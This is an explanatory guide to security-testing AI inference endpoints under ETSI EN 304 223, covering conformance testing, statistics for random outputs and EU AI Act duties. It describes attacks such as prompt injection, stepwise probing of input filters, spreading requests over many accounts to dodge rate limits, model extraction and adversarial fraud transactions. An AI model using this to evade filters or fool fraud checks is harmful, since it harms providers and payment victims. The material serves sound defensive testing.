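# Testing AI inference endpoints for adversarial inputs, model extraction and denial of service under ETSI's baseline security standards

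## What is an inference endpoint, and what do ETSI's standards ask of whoever runs one?

An inference endpoint is the network interface, usually an application programming interface (API), through which a deployed AI model receives inputs and returns outputs. "Inference" means running a trained model on new data. For example, a shop's payment software might send transaction details to an endpoint and get back a fraud score, or a developer's app might send a question and get back a paragraph of text. The model stays on the provider's machines, and customers pay for its outputs.

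Anyone who can open an account can probe the model. A customer can craft inputs that make it give wrong answers, record enough answers to build a copy, or send requests that take so much computation that other customers have to wait. The provider can do little to tell such a customer from an honest one at the first request.

In December 2025, ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its short numbered provisions are requirements if they use the verb "shall" and recommendations if they use "should". Several apply directly to endpoints, though they cover them less completely than one might expect.

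### Two example systems

EN 304 223 grew out of a British code of practice. The standard stays general, but Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes concrete systems at four imagined organisations and suggests controls for each. Two of these organisations run very different kinds of inference endpoint and will serve as the examples from here on.

The first is a fraud-detection API. A mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model (one that sorts inputs into categories), trains it on additional data, and hosts it. The system looks for fraudulent patterns only in transaction data and does not profile the people making the payments. The second is a platform on which a technology company sells developers API access to a large language model it developed. The model handles text, audio and images, and the developers use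 it to build virtual assistants and media tools.

### One request, from client to log

A request starts on the client, a program that the customer writes and runs. The customer chooses the input, the optional settings (for a language model, typically a maximum length for the answer), when to send each request and how many to have in progress at once. An attacker therefore starts with full control of the client, and knows whatever the provider's documentation discloses about input sizes, prices and limits.

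The first machine on the provider's side is the gateway, which receives all outside traffic, forwards it to the right service and rejects the excess. Sotiropoulos recommends a gateway with throttling, authentication and logging for both example systems. Outsiders mostly notice the gateway when it rejects their requests. An attacker can use a "too many requests" error to estimate the limit and then keep traffic below it.

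Authentication ties the request to an account. For the fraud-detection API, the guide uses OAuth, a protocol in which the client presents a token instead of a password. The attacker sees only acceptance or refusal, but can choose to present a genuine credential, a stolen one, or one from any of fifty accounts opened under different names. Once a credential is accepted, the system treats the attacker as a customer. The choice of credential matters because a rate limit (a cap on requests per key or user in a period) and a token quota (a cap on the amount of text a key may have processed or generated in a period) both count against an identity.

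Input checks come next. For the fraud-detection API, these mostly cover form, such as whether the amount is a number and the currency exists. The LLM platform needs more, and Sotiropoulos places its input sanitisation among its guardrails, the rules that constrain what an AI system accepts and does. Some providers also run a second model that checks each prompt and blocks those it classifies as hostile. An attacker can see which inputs get through, and can change a blocked input a little at a time to find roughly where the check starts blocking.

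The request then waits in a queue until a processor is free. Servers for large models usually process several waiting requests together, since the hardware is expensive and works most efficiently when full. Users can observe the queue only through delay. For a language model, this delay lengthens the time to first token, which is the time between sending a request and receiving the first word, or fragment of a word, of the answer. An attacker's requests also take up places in the queue, so one customer can delay others' requests without access to their accounts or data.

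The model server does the computation. A classifier makes one pass over its input and returns a result, using about the same amount of computation for each request. A language model generates its answer token by token, so longer answers take more computation, and whoever writes the prompt has a large influence on the length. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay hidden, but every answer is calculated from them and so reveals a little about the model. A score to four decimal places reveals far more than a bare "fraud" or "not fraud".

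The output filter runs after the model and can block an answer, remove parts of it or round off a score. The attacker sees only the filtered output. Many language-model endpoints send text as the model generates it, so the filter must decide before the answer is complete.

Two pieces of Sotiropoulos's advice for this stage conflict. In the guide's section on human oversight, he suggests that the LLM platform offer confidence scores and summaries of the model's reasoning, and that the fraud system show reviewers which features drove a score. In the section on infrastructure, he warns of customers who reverse engineer the model, and the details that help reviewers can also help those customers copy it. The fraud company can resolve this by showing the details only to its own reviewers. This is harder for the LLM platform, because the reviewer is often the customer.

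Last, the system writes a log. The attacker cannot read it but supplies much of its content. The log may be the only place where the defender can see an attempt to copy the model, since the attempt can consist of many thousands of requests that each look ordinary. Sotiropoulos suggests monitoring the fraud-detection API for an unusual volume of queries about high-risk transactions, and the LLM platform for sudden spikes of repetitive queries. The log also contains honest customers' requests, which makes it worth stealing.

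A tester who works with the provider can send requests as a customer would, then read the log and the queue from inside. With that access, the tester can answer questions that often can't be answered from outside, such as whether a filter blocked a prompt or the model itself declined to answer.

### What the attacks threaten

Security engineers traditionally divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) applies this division to each stage of a machine-learning system's life and finds challenges of all three kinds at only two stages: training, and deployment with inference. Tests of an endpoint fall into the same three categories.

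Adversarial inputs threaten an endpoint's integrity, meaning the correctness of its output. The typical attack on the fraud-detection API is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a thief might adjust the amount and timing of a payment until its fraud score falls below the alarm level. Attacks on the LLM platform are more often prompt injections, in which text placed in the model's input makes it follow instructions its operator did not intend.

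Model extraction threatens confidentiality: it means recovering a model's parameters, or building a working copy of it, from its answers. The training data can leak through the same answers, and ETSI's account of the inference stage is mostly about that danger. It describes membership inference (deciding from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data) and model inversion, which ETSI's documents define in two ways. In the problem statement, inversion means working back from a prediction to the input that produced it, while in EN 304 223 it means inferring sensitive information about the training data. Anyone who uses the term in a test report has to state which one they measured.

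ETSI's problem statement gives little detail on denial of service, which threatens availability. For the inference stage, it mentions attacks that cause catastrophic failure or malfunction, and evasion attacks, such as disguised malware, that bring malicious behaviour into the system. It deliberately leaves out challenges common to all software, which would explain why it omits ordinary floods of traffic. That does not explain why it omits resource exhaustion, meaning denial of service through requests that each take a lot of computation, rather than through a large number of requests. On a language model, that computation comes from the way the model generates text, so the problem is hardly common to all software.

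Each family is defined by the harm its attacks do, and one technique can belong to more than one family. A prompt that provokes a very long answer is an adversarial input that causes a denial of service. An attacker who has copied the fraud model can test adversarial examples on the copy, without the provider's rate limits or logging.

### EN 303 645, and where the AI standard came from

ETSI's best-known baseline security standard, EN 303 645, covers consumer devices rather than AI models. Its current edition, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), applies to products that connect to a network, such as toys, baby monitors, door locks and smart speakers, and to their interactions with associated services. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says on its *Consumer IoT* page that the standard mainly addresses manufacturers, who can follow it voluntarily.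 An AI API is not a consumer device, although the cloud service behind a smart speaker may well be one of the "associated services".

The provisions of EN 303 645 most relevant to an endpoint cover credential guessing, resilience to outages and input validation. The provision on credential guessing applies to API accounts almost unchanged. The one on outages concerns devices that lose their network or power, so a provider could meet it and still have its endpoint fail under a few hundred prompts that need a lot of computation. Input validation transfers least well, because it catches malformed data and adversarial examples are well formed. For example, a thief might choose to make a payment of 499.50 at ten in the morning because the model misjudges it, and that payment would pass every format check.

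The form of EN 303 645 does carry over. It consists of short provisions that state an outcome and mostly leave the method to the implementer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes TS 103 701, a separate specification for assessing products against those provisions. Guidance in this form can fairly be called "EN 303 645 style", but the label implies nothing more. EN 303 645 is not among the 25 entries in EN 304 223's reference list. A provider that claimed conformance to EN 303 645 for an AI API would be citing the wrong standard.

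The AI standard grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code published on 31 January that the government intended from the outset as the basis for an ETSI standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write the accompanying guide. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) set out the plan to submit both documents to ETSI. ETSI published the code's successor, TS 104 223, in April and its own guide, TR 104 128, in May.

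TS 104 223 is a technical specification, a lighter document than a European Standard. It contains 13 principles, which expand to 72 items that an organisation can track (ETSI, 2025). ETSI adopted the text as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, after an approval process that began in September, and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026). National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. EN 303 645 had taken a similar route from specification to European Standard some years earlier (EFFRA, *ETSI EN 303 645*).

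The provisions that matter for endpoints kept their wording between April and December. The British code, as Sotiropoulos quotes it, requires a Developer who offers an API to apply "appropriate controls" against attacks through it. ETSI dropped "appropriate", which makes it harder to argue that a weak control was enough in the circumstances.

The other change favours the provider. The April specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for its application, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In EN 304 223 every outside document is informative, so conformance requires none of them. A tester may use NIST's taxonomy, another one, or one written for the test.

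### Who has to do what

ETSI assigns the provisions of EN 304 223 to roles. A Developer is any organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. A System Operator is any organisation responsible for deploying a model or system within its own infrastructure, or for maintaining it. A firm that builds a model and deploys it holds both roles.

The fraud-detection company is therefore both a Developer and a System Operator, since further training counts as adapting a model and the company hosts the result. So is the LLM provider, which runs its own model on its own service. A shop that builds a virtual assistant on the provider's platform is the System Operator of that assistant. It has to test before deployment and keep logs, but it can't see the platform's gateway, queue or filters, so the words "with support from Developers" in provision 5.2.5-2 matter a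 great deal to it.

| Provision | Force | Responsible role | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | shall | Developers and System Operators | Design and build the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure |
| 5.2.2-2 | shall | Developers who offer an API to outside customers or collaborators | Apply controls that mitigate attacks through the API, for example limits on access rate |
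| 5.2.2-5 | shall | Developers and System Operators | Create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan |
| 5.2.5-1 | shall | Developers | Ensure that everything released to System Operators or End-users has gone through testing in a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | shall | System Operators | Test before deployment, with support from Developers |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | should | System Operators and Developers | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
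| 5.2.5-4 | should | Developers | Evaluate outputs so that users cannot reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | should | Developers | Evaluate outputs so that users do not gain unintended influence over the system |
| 5.4.1-2 | should | Developers | Treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing |
| 5.4.2-1 | shall | System Operators | Log system and user actions |
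| 5.4.2-2 | should | System Operators | Analyse the logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour |

Provision 5.2.2-2 applies only to Developers. A company that hosts somebody else's open model unchanged and sells access to it is probably a Developer, because a model combined with a gateway, filters and billing is arguably a new AI system, and whoever creates an AI system is a Developer. But the company could claim to be only a System Operator, so it makes sense to settle the roles in writing before a conformance assessment, in which an assessor checks the system against each provision and records a verdict.

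ETSI requires limits on attacks through the API (a "shall"), and its example is a cap on access rate to hinder reverse engineering. It only recommends checking whether the outputs permit reverse engineering (a "should"). A Developer can therefore install a rate limit, never measure whether anyone could copy the model, and still reasonably argue that it has met every requirement related to extraction.

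Provision 5.1.2-2 does not obviously close this gap. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Someone copying the fraud model may send ordinary transactions and receive correct scores, which on a literal reading is not an adversarial attack. There is a similar gap in logging, where System Operators must keep a log but nobody is obliged to analyse it.

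EN 304 223 addresses denial of service even less directly, and the term appears in none of its provisions. The nearest are 5.1.2-2, which mentions system failure, and two provisions about what happens afterwards. Of these two, 5.2.2-5 covers incident and recovery plans, and 5.2.1-3 requires System Operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems. The example in 5.2.2-2 mentions an attacker who might "overwhelm defences", but it concerns an attempt to poison the model quickly, that is, to corrupt it with malicious training data.

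The broad reading is probably still right. An attack that stops the service through the API is an attack on the AI system via the API, so 5.2.2-2 requires a control against it. Sotiropoulos supports this reading by listing "Model Denial of Service" among the threats his guide addresses. For the LLM platform, he recommends an incident plan for model overload that includes temporarily restricting access and switching to a backup model. But an assessor who works only from the text of EN 304 223 could pass an endpoint that nobody had tested under load.

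The provisions in the table also contain no numbers. They don't specify what share of attacks an endpoint has to withstand, how large the rate limit should be, or a query budget (the number of requests a tester or attacker may send). ETSI has assigned the method for reaching a verdict to a companion document, TS 104 216. Sotiropoulos states that the guide omits how to verify conformity to each provision, and he gives the recommended rate limit for the LLM platform only as "X requests per minute per user".

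## How does an ETSI provision become a test with a verdict?

ETSI's TS 103 701 contains a group of test cases for each provision of EN 303 645, its baseline standard for consumer devices. It is the closest model for anyone who has to reach a verdict on an AI endpoint today. Its vocabulary comes from telecommunications. According to ETSI's *Conformance Testing*, most ETSI test specifications follow ISO/IEC 9646, a methodology for the whole process of developing such tests.

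### What the supplier declares and what the laboratory tests

Under TS 103 701, a supplier (usually the manufacturer) asks a test laboratory to assess a product. The laboratory can be an independent body, an organisation that represents users, or a department of the supplier. ETSI leaves it to whoever runs the certification scheme to decide who is competent to test.

Before testing starts, the supplier identifies the product and completes an Implementation Conformance Statement (ICS), which lists all the provisions and marks each "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (not applicable). The supplier must justify every "No" and "N/A" in writing. For each "Yes", it then explains in a second document, the Implementation eXtra Information for Testing (IXIT), how the product meets the provision. This gives the laboratory some knowledge of the design, though much less than the source code would.

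The laboratory checks the statement for consistency. The product fails if the supplier answers "No" to a mandatory provision or wrongly marks a provision "N/A". For example, a supplier can't write "N/A" for a provision about software updates if the device has an update mechanism. The laboratory then writes a test plan and chooses its own tools, since ETSI doesn't prescribe any.

Most provisions have two kinds of test case. In a conceptual test, the laboratory reads the IXIT and judges whether the design, as described, meets the provision. In a functional test, the laboratory uses the product to see whether it behaves as described.

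Each test case ends in PASS, FAIL or INCONCLUSIVE, where INCONCLUSIVE means the laboratory lacked the tools or information to run the test properly. If any test case fails, the group of tests for that provision fails, and if any group fails, the product fails.

Recommended provisions are much easier to avoid. A supplier can write "No" against a "should", and the laboratory only has to check that a justification exists, not whether it is any good. If a product fails a recommended provision that the supplier had claimed, the supplier can withdraw the claim, add a justification and reuse the other results to get a PASS. ETSI suggests publishing the ICS with the verdict, which would at least let buyers see what the supplier left out.

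If an assessor applied the same rules to EN 304 223, a fraud-detection company could write "No" against provision 5.2.5-4, which covers reverse engineering, give "low risk" as its reason and still pass.

### A device provision: guessing the code of a door lock

Provision 5.1-5 of EN 303 645 concerns brute-force attacks, which try every possible password until one works. For a door lock that accepts a six-digit code over the home network, the supplier might write "Yes" in the ICS. In the IXIT, under "Brute Force Prevention", it would then write that the lock ignores all attempts for one minute after five wrong codes.

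In the conceptual test, the laboratory has to judge whether a limit of five attempts a minute makes brute force impracticable. At that rate, an attacker needs about 139 days to try all one million six-digit codes, and half that on average to find the right one. ETSI sets no threshold. It lists suitable measures, such as delays, lockouts and two-factor authentication, and leaves the rest to the laboratory's expertise. One laboratory might accept 139 days because a burglar has quicker ways into a house, while another might reject it because the attack can run unattended and the lock will stay on the door for years.

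In the functional test, the laboratory scans the lock for login mechanisms that the supplier did not document, such as a forgotten maintenance account. It then tries to brute-force every mechanism. The lock passes if the scan finds nothing undocumented and there is no indication that the protection works differently from its description.

The lock would fail the functional test if the one-minute pause did not exist, but it would pass if the pause worked as described and was far too short to stop anyone. Only the conceptual test, which relies on judgement, can catch a protection that works as designed but is too weak.

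Such judgements vary between laboratories, so the German authorities have added detail. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes Germany's BSI as saying that TS 103 701 "ensures that test results are comparable".

BSI wrote its *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701* because it considered both ETSI documents too generic for an assessment without further detail. Catalogues still list the 2021 edition of TS 103 701 as current, but ETSI wrote it against the 2020 edition of EN 303 645, which a 2024 edition has since replaced.

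### The same steps for the fraud-detection API

The fraud-detection company has outside customers, so it has to write "Yes" against provision 5.2.2-2 of EN 304 223, on attacks through the API.

An endpoint is harder to identify than a lock, which has a model number and a software version. The endpoint's behaviour depends on the model version, the score that triggers an alarm, the gateway's settings and the input checks, and the company can change any of these in an afternoon. The form should list them all with a date, because the verdict applies only to that combination.

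The laboratory also needs a different kind of access. ETSI assumes that a device laboratory does not control the cloud services behind the device, but an API consists entirely of cloud services. The laboratory can test the live service as a customer, which risks disturbing other customers, or ask for a separate copy of the service and its logs. If it uses a copy, it has to confirm that the copy has the same limits and filters as the live service.

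ETSI has not published a test group for 5.2.2-2 in the style of TS 103 701, so the one below is only a suggestion.

| Test unit | Kind | What the laboratory does | PASS if |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Conceptual | Reads the company's list of attacks through the API and the control for each | Every attack has a control that could plausibly hinder it, with a stated effect |
| b | Functional | Looks for undocumented routes to the model, such as an old API version or a bulk-upload address | It finds none |
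| c | Functional | Exceeds the documented rate limit, with one key and then with several keys | The gateway rejects requests at the documented point |
| d | Functional | Runs each listed attack while staying within the limits | The attack achieves no more than the company stated |

Units a to c follow the door lock closely. Unit d is added because a rate limit can work perfectly and still protect very little. Suppose the company allows 60 requests a minute per key and, purely for illustration, that 50,000 answers are enough to build a working copy of the model. One customer could collect those answers in under 14 hours without exceeding the limit. If the company had claimed that copying would take longer than that, the endpoint would pass unit c and fail unit d.

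According to ETSI's *Consumer IoT security*, TS 103 701 tests against EN 303 645 and does not extend it, and an AI counterpart would presumably follow the same principle. Unit d could be criticised for going beyond the provision, but 5.2.2-2 requires controls that "mitigate attacks", and it is hard to see how a laboratory could confirm mitigation without attempting an attack. The word "mitigate" is vague, since a control that makes copying 5% slower arguably mitigates it, so unit d compares the result with a figure that the company commits to in advance.

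The device method also allows a supplier to submit existing certificates in place of tests, if their scope and depth match those of the tests. An API provider will often have a certificate from its cloud host. This may well cover floods of network traffic but is unlikely to cover adversarial examples or model extraction, so the laboratory should accept it for part of the provision at most.

ETSI designed the device tests in TS 103 701 for common threats and excluded highly targeted or sophisticated attacks. A thief who probes a fraud model, or a competitor who copies it, has picked a specific target and may spend weeks on it. An assessor who adapts the TS 103 701 format to inference endpoints should therefore plan for targeted, sustained attacks.

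### TS 104 216 and the missing numbers

ETSI intends TS 104 216 to do for EN 304 223 what TS 103 701 does for the device standard. In January 2026, a notice on wired-gov described TS 104 216 as in development. In May, ETSI's *A world first* (2026) covered the new standard, its implementation guide and its mapping to the EU AI Act but did not mention TS 104 216, so it was probably still unpublished. There is no clear sign that ETSI has released it since, although a release could have attracted little notice.

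Very little is known about the contents of TS 104 216. Its title is "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)", and ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. It is unclear whether it uses an ICS and an IXIT, or whether it contains functional tests. ETSI published the device standard in June 2020 and its test specification 14 months later. The same gap would put TS 104 216 in early 2027, but one precedent is weak evidence.

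Until then, assessors have no thresholds. Sotiropoulos had some reason to leave the rate limit as "X", because the right number depends on the attack and on what honest customers need.

In the fraud-detection example, the company would have to allow only about one request a minute to make a single-account attacker wait 30 days for 50,000 answers. If the attacker had ten accounts, the limit would have to be one request every nine minutes per account. A busy shop could not use a service with limits this low, so the company can't choose a useful X by considering only the copying threat. It would have to combine a looser limit with other controls, such as less detailed scores or checks for linked accounts, and test the combination.

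### ETSI's methods for testing the model

ETSI's technical report *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes how to find weaknesses in a model. Its three parts cover techniques for generating test inputs, adequacy criteria for deciding when to stop, and oracles for deciding whether an output is a pass or a failure. A tester needs all three. Without an oracle, the tester can't score an attack tool's outputs, and without an adequacy criterion, there is no principled reason to stop after a hundred attempts rather than a million.

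Some of the techniques come from ordinary software testing. In fuzzing, the tester repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the alterations that make the system do something new. In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two systems and investigates any disagreement. The fraud company could do this with the old and new versions of its model. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks whether outputs follow a known relation. ETSI's example is the sine function, which has to return the same value when its input increases by a full turn. Similarly, a fraud model should give a transaction the same score when its fields arrive in a different order.

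Most of the techniques are adversarial attacks, and ETSI compares 20 of them. Twelve require full knowledge of the model, and many of these use its gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. The other eight need only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, as a customer can. ETSI rates seven of them "low" for query efficiency and one "medium". Query efficiency matters for an endpoint with a rate limit, where each query takes time and costs money.

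The ratings look unreliable, though. The Square Attack gets a "low", but the title of the paper that introduced it, which ETSI cites, calls it "query-efficient". Testers should count the queries themselves.

The oracle is often the hardest part, because nobody knows all the correct outputs of an AI system in advance. ETSI calls this the "test oracle problem". For the fraud model, a tester can start from past transactions that investigators have confirmed as fraudulent, and count a failure whenever a small change gets one of them approved. The changed transaction must still be fraudulent, and judging that takes some knowledge of payments. New kinds of transaction have no confirmed answer. For such cases, the report suggests statistical oracles and "pseudo" oracles. Pseudo oracles include differential testing, metamorphic relations, and checks for "not a number", an error value that shows a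 calculation has failed.

The adequacy criteria mostly measure how much of a neural network the tests have exercised. Neuron coverage, the simplest, is the share of the network's units that at least one test input has activated. Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's activations for a test input differ from its activations for the training data. ETSI also covers robustness measures that can serve as a stopping rule, such as whether any input within a set distance of a given input changes the model's answer.

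Coverage is a doubtful guide to security, as "There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks" (Dong et al., 2019) suggests. A tester outside the company also cannot compute it, because it depends on the network's internal values. For an endpoint, a fixed query limit together with a required attack success rate is probably a more useful stopping rule.

ETSI's report excludes the machine-learning component's integration with the rest of the system, so on an endpoint it covers only the model server and omits the gateway, authentication, queue, output filter and log. All 20 attacks are designed to produce wrong outputs. None measures how long a request occupies the hardware, and the report includes model copying only as a way to prepare adversarial examples. It is therefore of some use for testing adversarial inputs and of very little use for extraction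 or denial of service.

It also fits language models poorly. Its newest reference dates from 2021, before chatbots became widespread, and its attacks mostly rely on small changes to images. A tester can brighten a pixel by 1% but has no equivalent small step between two words. The image attacks also depend on a "true label", a concept that doesn't work for text because a question can have thousands of acceptable answers. The methods still apply to the LLM platform's image input, and perhaps to its audio input.

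Some of the general ideas still apply to language models. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in English should also refuse it in French, which is a metamorphic relation. ETSI warns that a system might recognise the test inputs and behave differently for them. This warning is, if anything, more relevant to a language model, whose training data may include published test sets.

ETSI has announced a further report on generative AI, TR 104 159. The January announcement covered deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality risks and copyright, so the report may not fill the gaps for endpoint testers.

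### Verdicts when the output is random

ETSI attributes non-determinism to systems that keep learning while in use, which can answer the same input differently at different times. A language model can also do this when nobody has changed it, because the server usually picks each token partly by chance. The model can refuse a prompt and then comply when the same prompt is sent again. A tester can often reduce this randomness with a setting, but attackers can choose a different one.

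Suppose a hostile prompt succeeds 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing the problem. After ten tries, the chance is still about 82%, and it falls to 5% only after around 150.

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no successful attacks in 300 independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below about 1%. With none in 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

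A test plan for random outputs needs a threshold, a number of trials and a decision rule, and the laboratory should fix all of them before testing. With a threshold of 1% and 300 trials, a sensible rule would be:

- No failures: PASS, because the true rate is probably below 1%.
- Seven or more failures: FAIL, because a rate of 1% or less would produce this many less than 5% of the time.
- One to six failures: INCONCLUSIVE, because the results are compatible with rates on either side of the threshold.

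This stretches ETSI's definition of INCONCLUSIVE, which covers missing tools or information, but too few trials is arguably a kind of missing information. The laboratory can then run more trials, if it has written down in advance how many. Otherwise a supplier could keep asking for new tests until one passed. An endpoint with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing at least once in five tests is more than 20%.

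ETSI's rule that one failure fails the product also works badly here. If a single bad answer counts as a failure, an endpoint that misbehaves in 0.1% of trials will fail about a third of the time when a laboratory runs 400 trials, and about 86% of the time when it runs 2,000. A laboratory that tests more thoroughly is therefore more likely to reject the same product, and suppliers would soon learn to choose laboratories that run fewer trials.

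The rule of three requires independent trials. Running one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt. Running 300 different prompts gives an average over the collection they came from, but an attacker will look for the worst prompt. The same holds for the fraud model. It normally gives the same score for the same input, so repeating one transaction is pointless, but 300 transactions drawn at random from a defined population support the same calculation.

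The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 500 attempts succeeds at least once about 92% of the time. To keep that chance to 5% for an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.005%, and demonstrating that takes around 58,000 trials without a failure. Few laboratories will pay for that many trials, at least if people have to score the answers. A provider might do better to limit the number of attempts and test whether the limit holds.

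### What the tests count for in law

Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act bear most directly on this kind of testing. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing, but Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. A rule like the one above, with a threshold and a number of trials, fits that wording well.

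The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The fraud-detection API probably falls outside Article 15, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

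Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers have to evaluate their models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The LLM platform may well fall under this article, depending on the size of its model. But the adversarial testing has to look for systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety, so a provider could do it thoroughly without testing whether one customer's prompts slow down the service for others.

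Conformance to EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with either article. Under Article 40, that presumption comes from following harmonised standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists "None" under directives or regulations, and ETSI does not claim harmonised status in the text.

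ETSI says the standard is "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions. It also says that a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. ETSI has published an article-by-article mapping between the Act and its standards. The mapping may help a provider organise its evidence, but it has no legal effect.

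Contracts can still make the standard binding. Provision 5.1.2-7 requires a Developer or System Operator that works with an external provider to carry out due diligence, and recommends making sure that the provider follows EN 304 223. A shop that wants to claim conformance for its virtual assistant therefore has a reason to ask the LLM platform for test results. Without a published conformance method, the contract should name the tests, the thresholds and the number of trials, or the two companies may later disagree about what "conformant" means.

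## How is a classifier behind an API tested against adversarial inputs?

In unit d of the test group suggested above for provision 5.2.2-2, the laboratory runs each listed attack while staying within the endpoint's limits. For the fraud-detection API, that list would start with adversarial examples. To test for them, the laboratory has to decide which alterations to the input count, what the attacker can see and how many queries the attacker may send.

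### Which changes count

In the usual formulation, a classifier f gives a label to an input x whose correct label is y. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y and x′ lies in an allowed set around x. Without the allowed set the task is trivial, because a thief could always get a fraudulent payment approved by changing it into an ordinary grocery purchase.

Most of this research concerns images, where the allowed set usually contains everything within a distance ε of the original. The three common measures of distance are L0, which counts how many values changed; L2, the straight-line distance; and L-infinity, the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes one field of a transaction by 3 units and another by 4, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 5 and the L-infinity distance is 4. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every value as long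 as each changes only a little. This suits images because few people notice when every pixel gets slightly brighter.

A plain distance limit suits transactions badly. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that work with tables of data. They note that some fields can't change, others have a fixed range or format, and many depend on one another. A plain distance limit ignores these constraints, so it would let a thief make an account two weeks older, which is impossible, but not halve the transaction amount, which is easy.

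For the fraud API, a list of feasible changes works better than a distance limit. The list below is invented, and someone who knows payments would need to write a real one.

| Field | Can the thief change it? | Rule for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | 80% to 100% of the original, in whole cents |
| Merchant | Yes | Any real merchant that sells goods that are easy to resell |
| Time | Yes | Within 24 hours of the original |
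| Merchant's country | Only through the merchant | Must match the merchant |
| Account age | No | Fixed |
| Payments from the account in the past hour | Only upwards | Rises by one with each real attempt |

The 80% floor is there because a thief who has to give up most of the money gains little by fooling the model.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of such rules matters. They trained neural networks on public financial data and attacked them with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, which for numerical fields meant a tenth of a standard deviation. In one version of the test, they ran an ordinary attack and discarded the results that broke a rule. In another, they repaired the record after every step of the attack, for example by recalculating a loan's monthly instalment from its amount, interest rate and term. In the strictest version, they also froze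 the fields that an attacker can't control.

On a consumer loan dataset, discarding invalid results after the attack left 3.7 successful examples, averaged over three runs, so a tester using this method would have concluded that the model was almost impossible to attack successfully. Repairing the examples during the attack gave 2,071.0, and repairing plus freezing gave 2,832.3.

The paper's figures imply that the model changed its answer about 2,830 times under each version of the attack, roughly a tenth of the 26,800 or so loans in the test set. With repairs alone, 27% of those records still broke some rule, and with freezing none did, which would explain why the attack did better with fewer fields to change. Zeng and colleagues count changes in either direction, so some of these may be good borrowers whom the model newly rejected. The fraud company should count only fraudulent payments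 that become approved.

A set of online card payments is closer to the company's case. There, repairs gave 93.7 successes and freezing cut them to 4.3, apparently because the model relied mostly on fields that a thief can't change. That is encouraging, but the test was mild. As the paper describes it, a step of 0.1 can never change a category, because the repair changes it straight back. The simulated thieves could therefore adjust numbers but, unlike real thieves, could not switch to a different type of card or product.

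### What the attacker can see

The fraud API has at least two kinds of attacker. A thief who has registered as a shop gets a score for every transaction submitted, while a thief at a shop's checkout sees only whether the payment went through. The company's testers can see the whole model, which neither thief can, and they should use that access because it often lets them find weaknesses faster.

A tester who has the full model can compute the gradient and run projected gradient descent without querying the live endpoint. The method starts from a slightly randomised copy of the input and uses the gradient to move every value a small step in the direction that increases the model's error. It then projects the result, moving any value that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed one, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues used ten steps. The rules in the table above are most naturally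 enforced during the projection.

But many fraud models have no useful gradient. Zeng and colleagues describe gradient-boosted decision trees as a common choice in production. A tree scores a payment through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the amount is over 200 euros, so a small change to the payment usually doesn't change the score.

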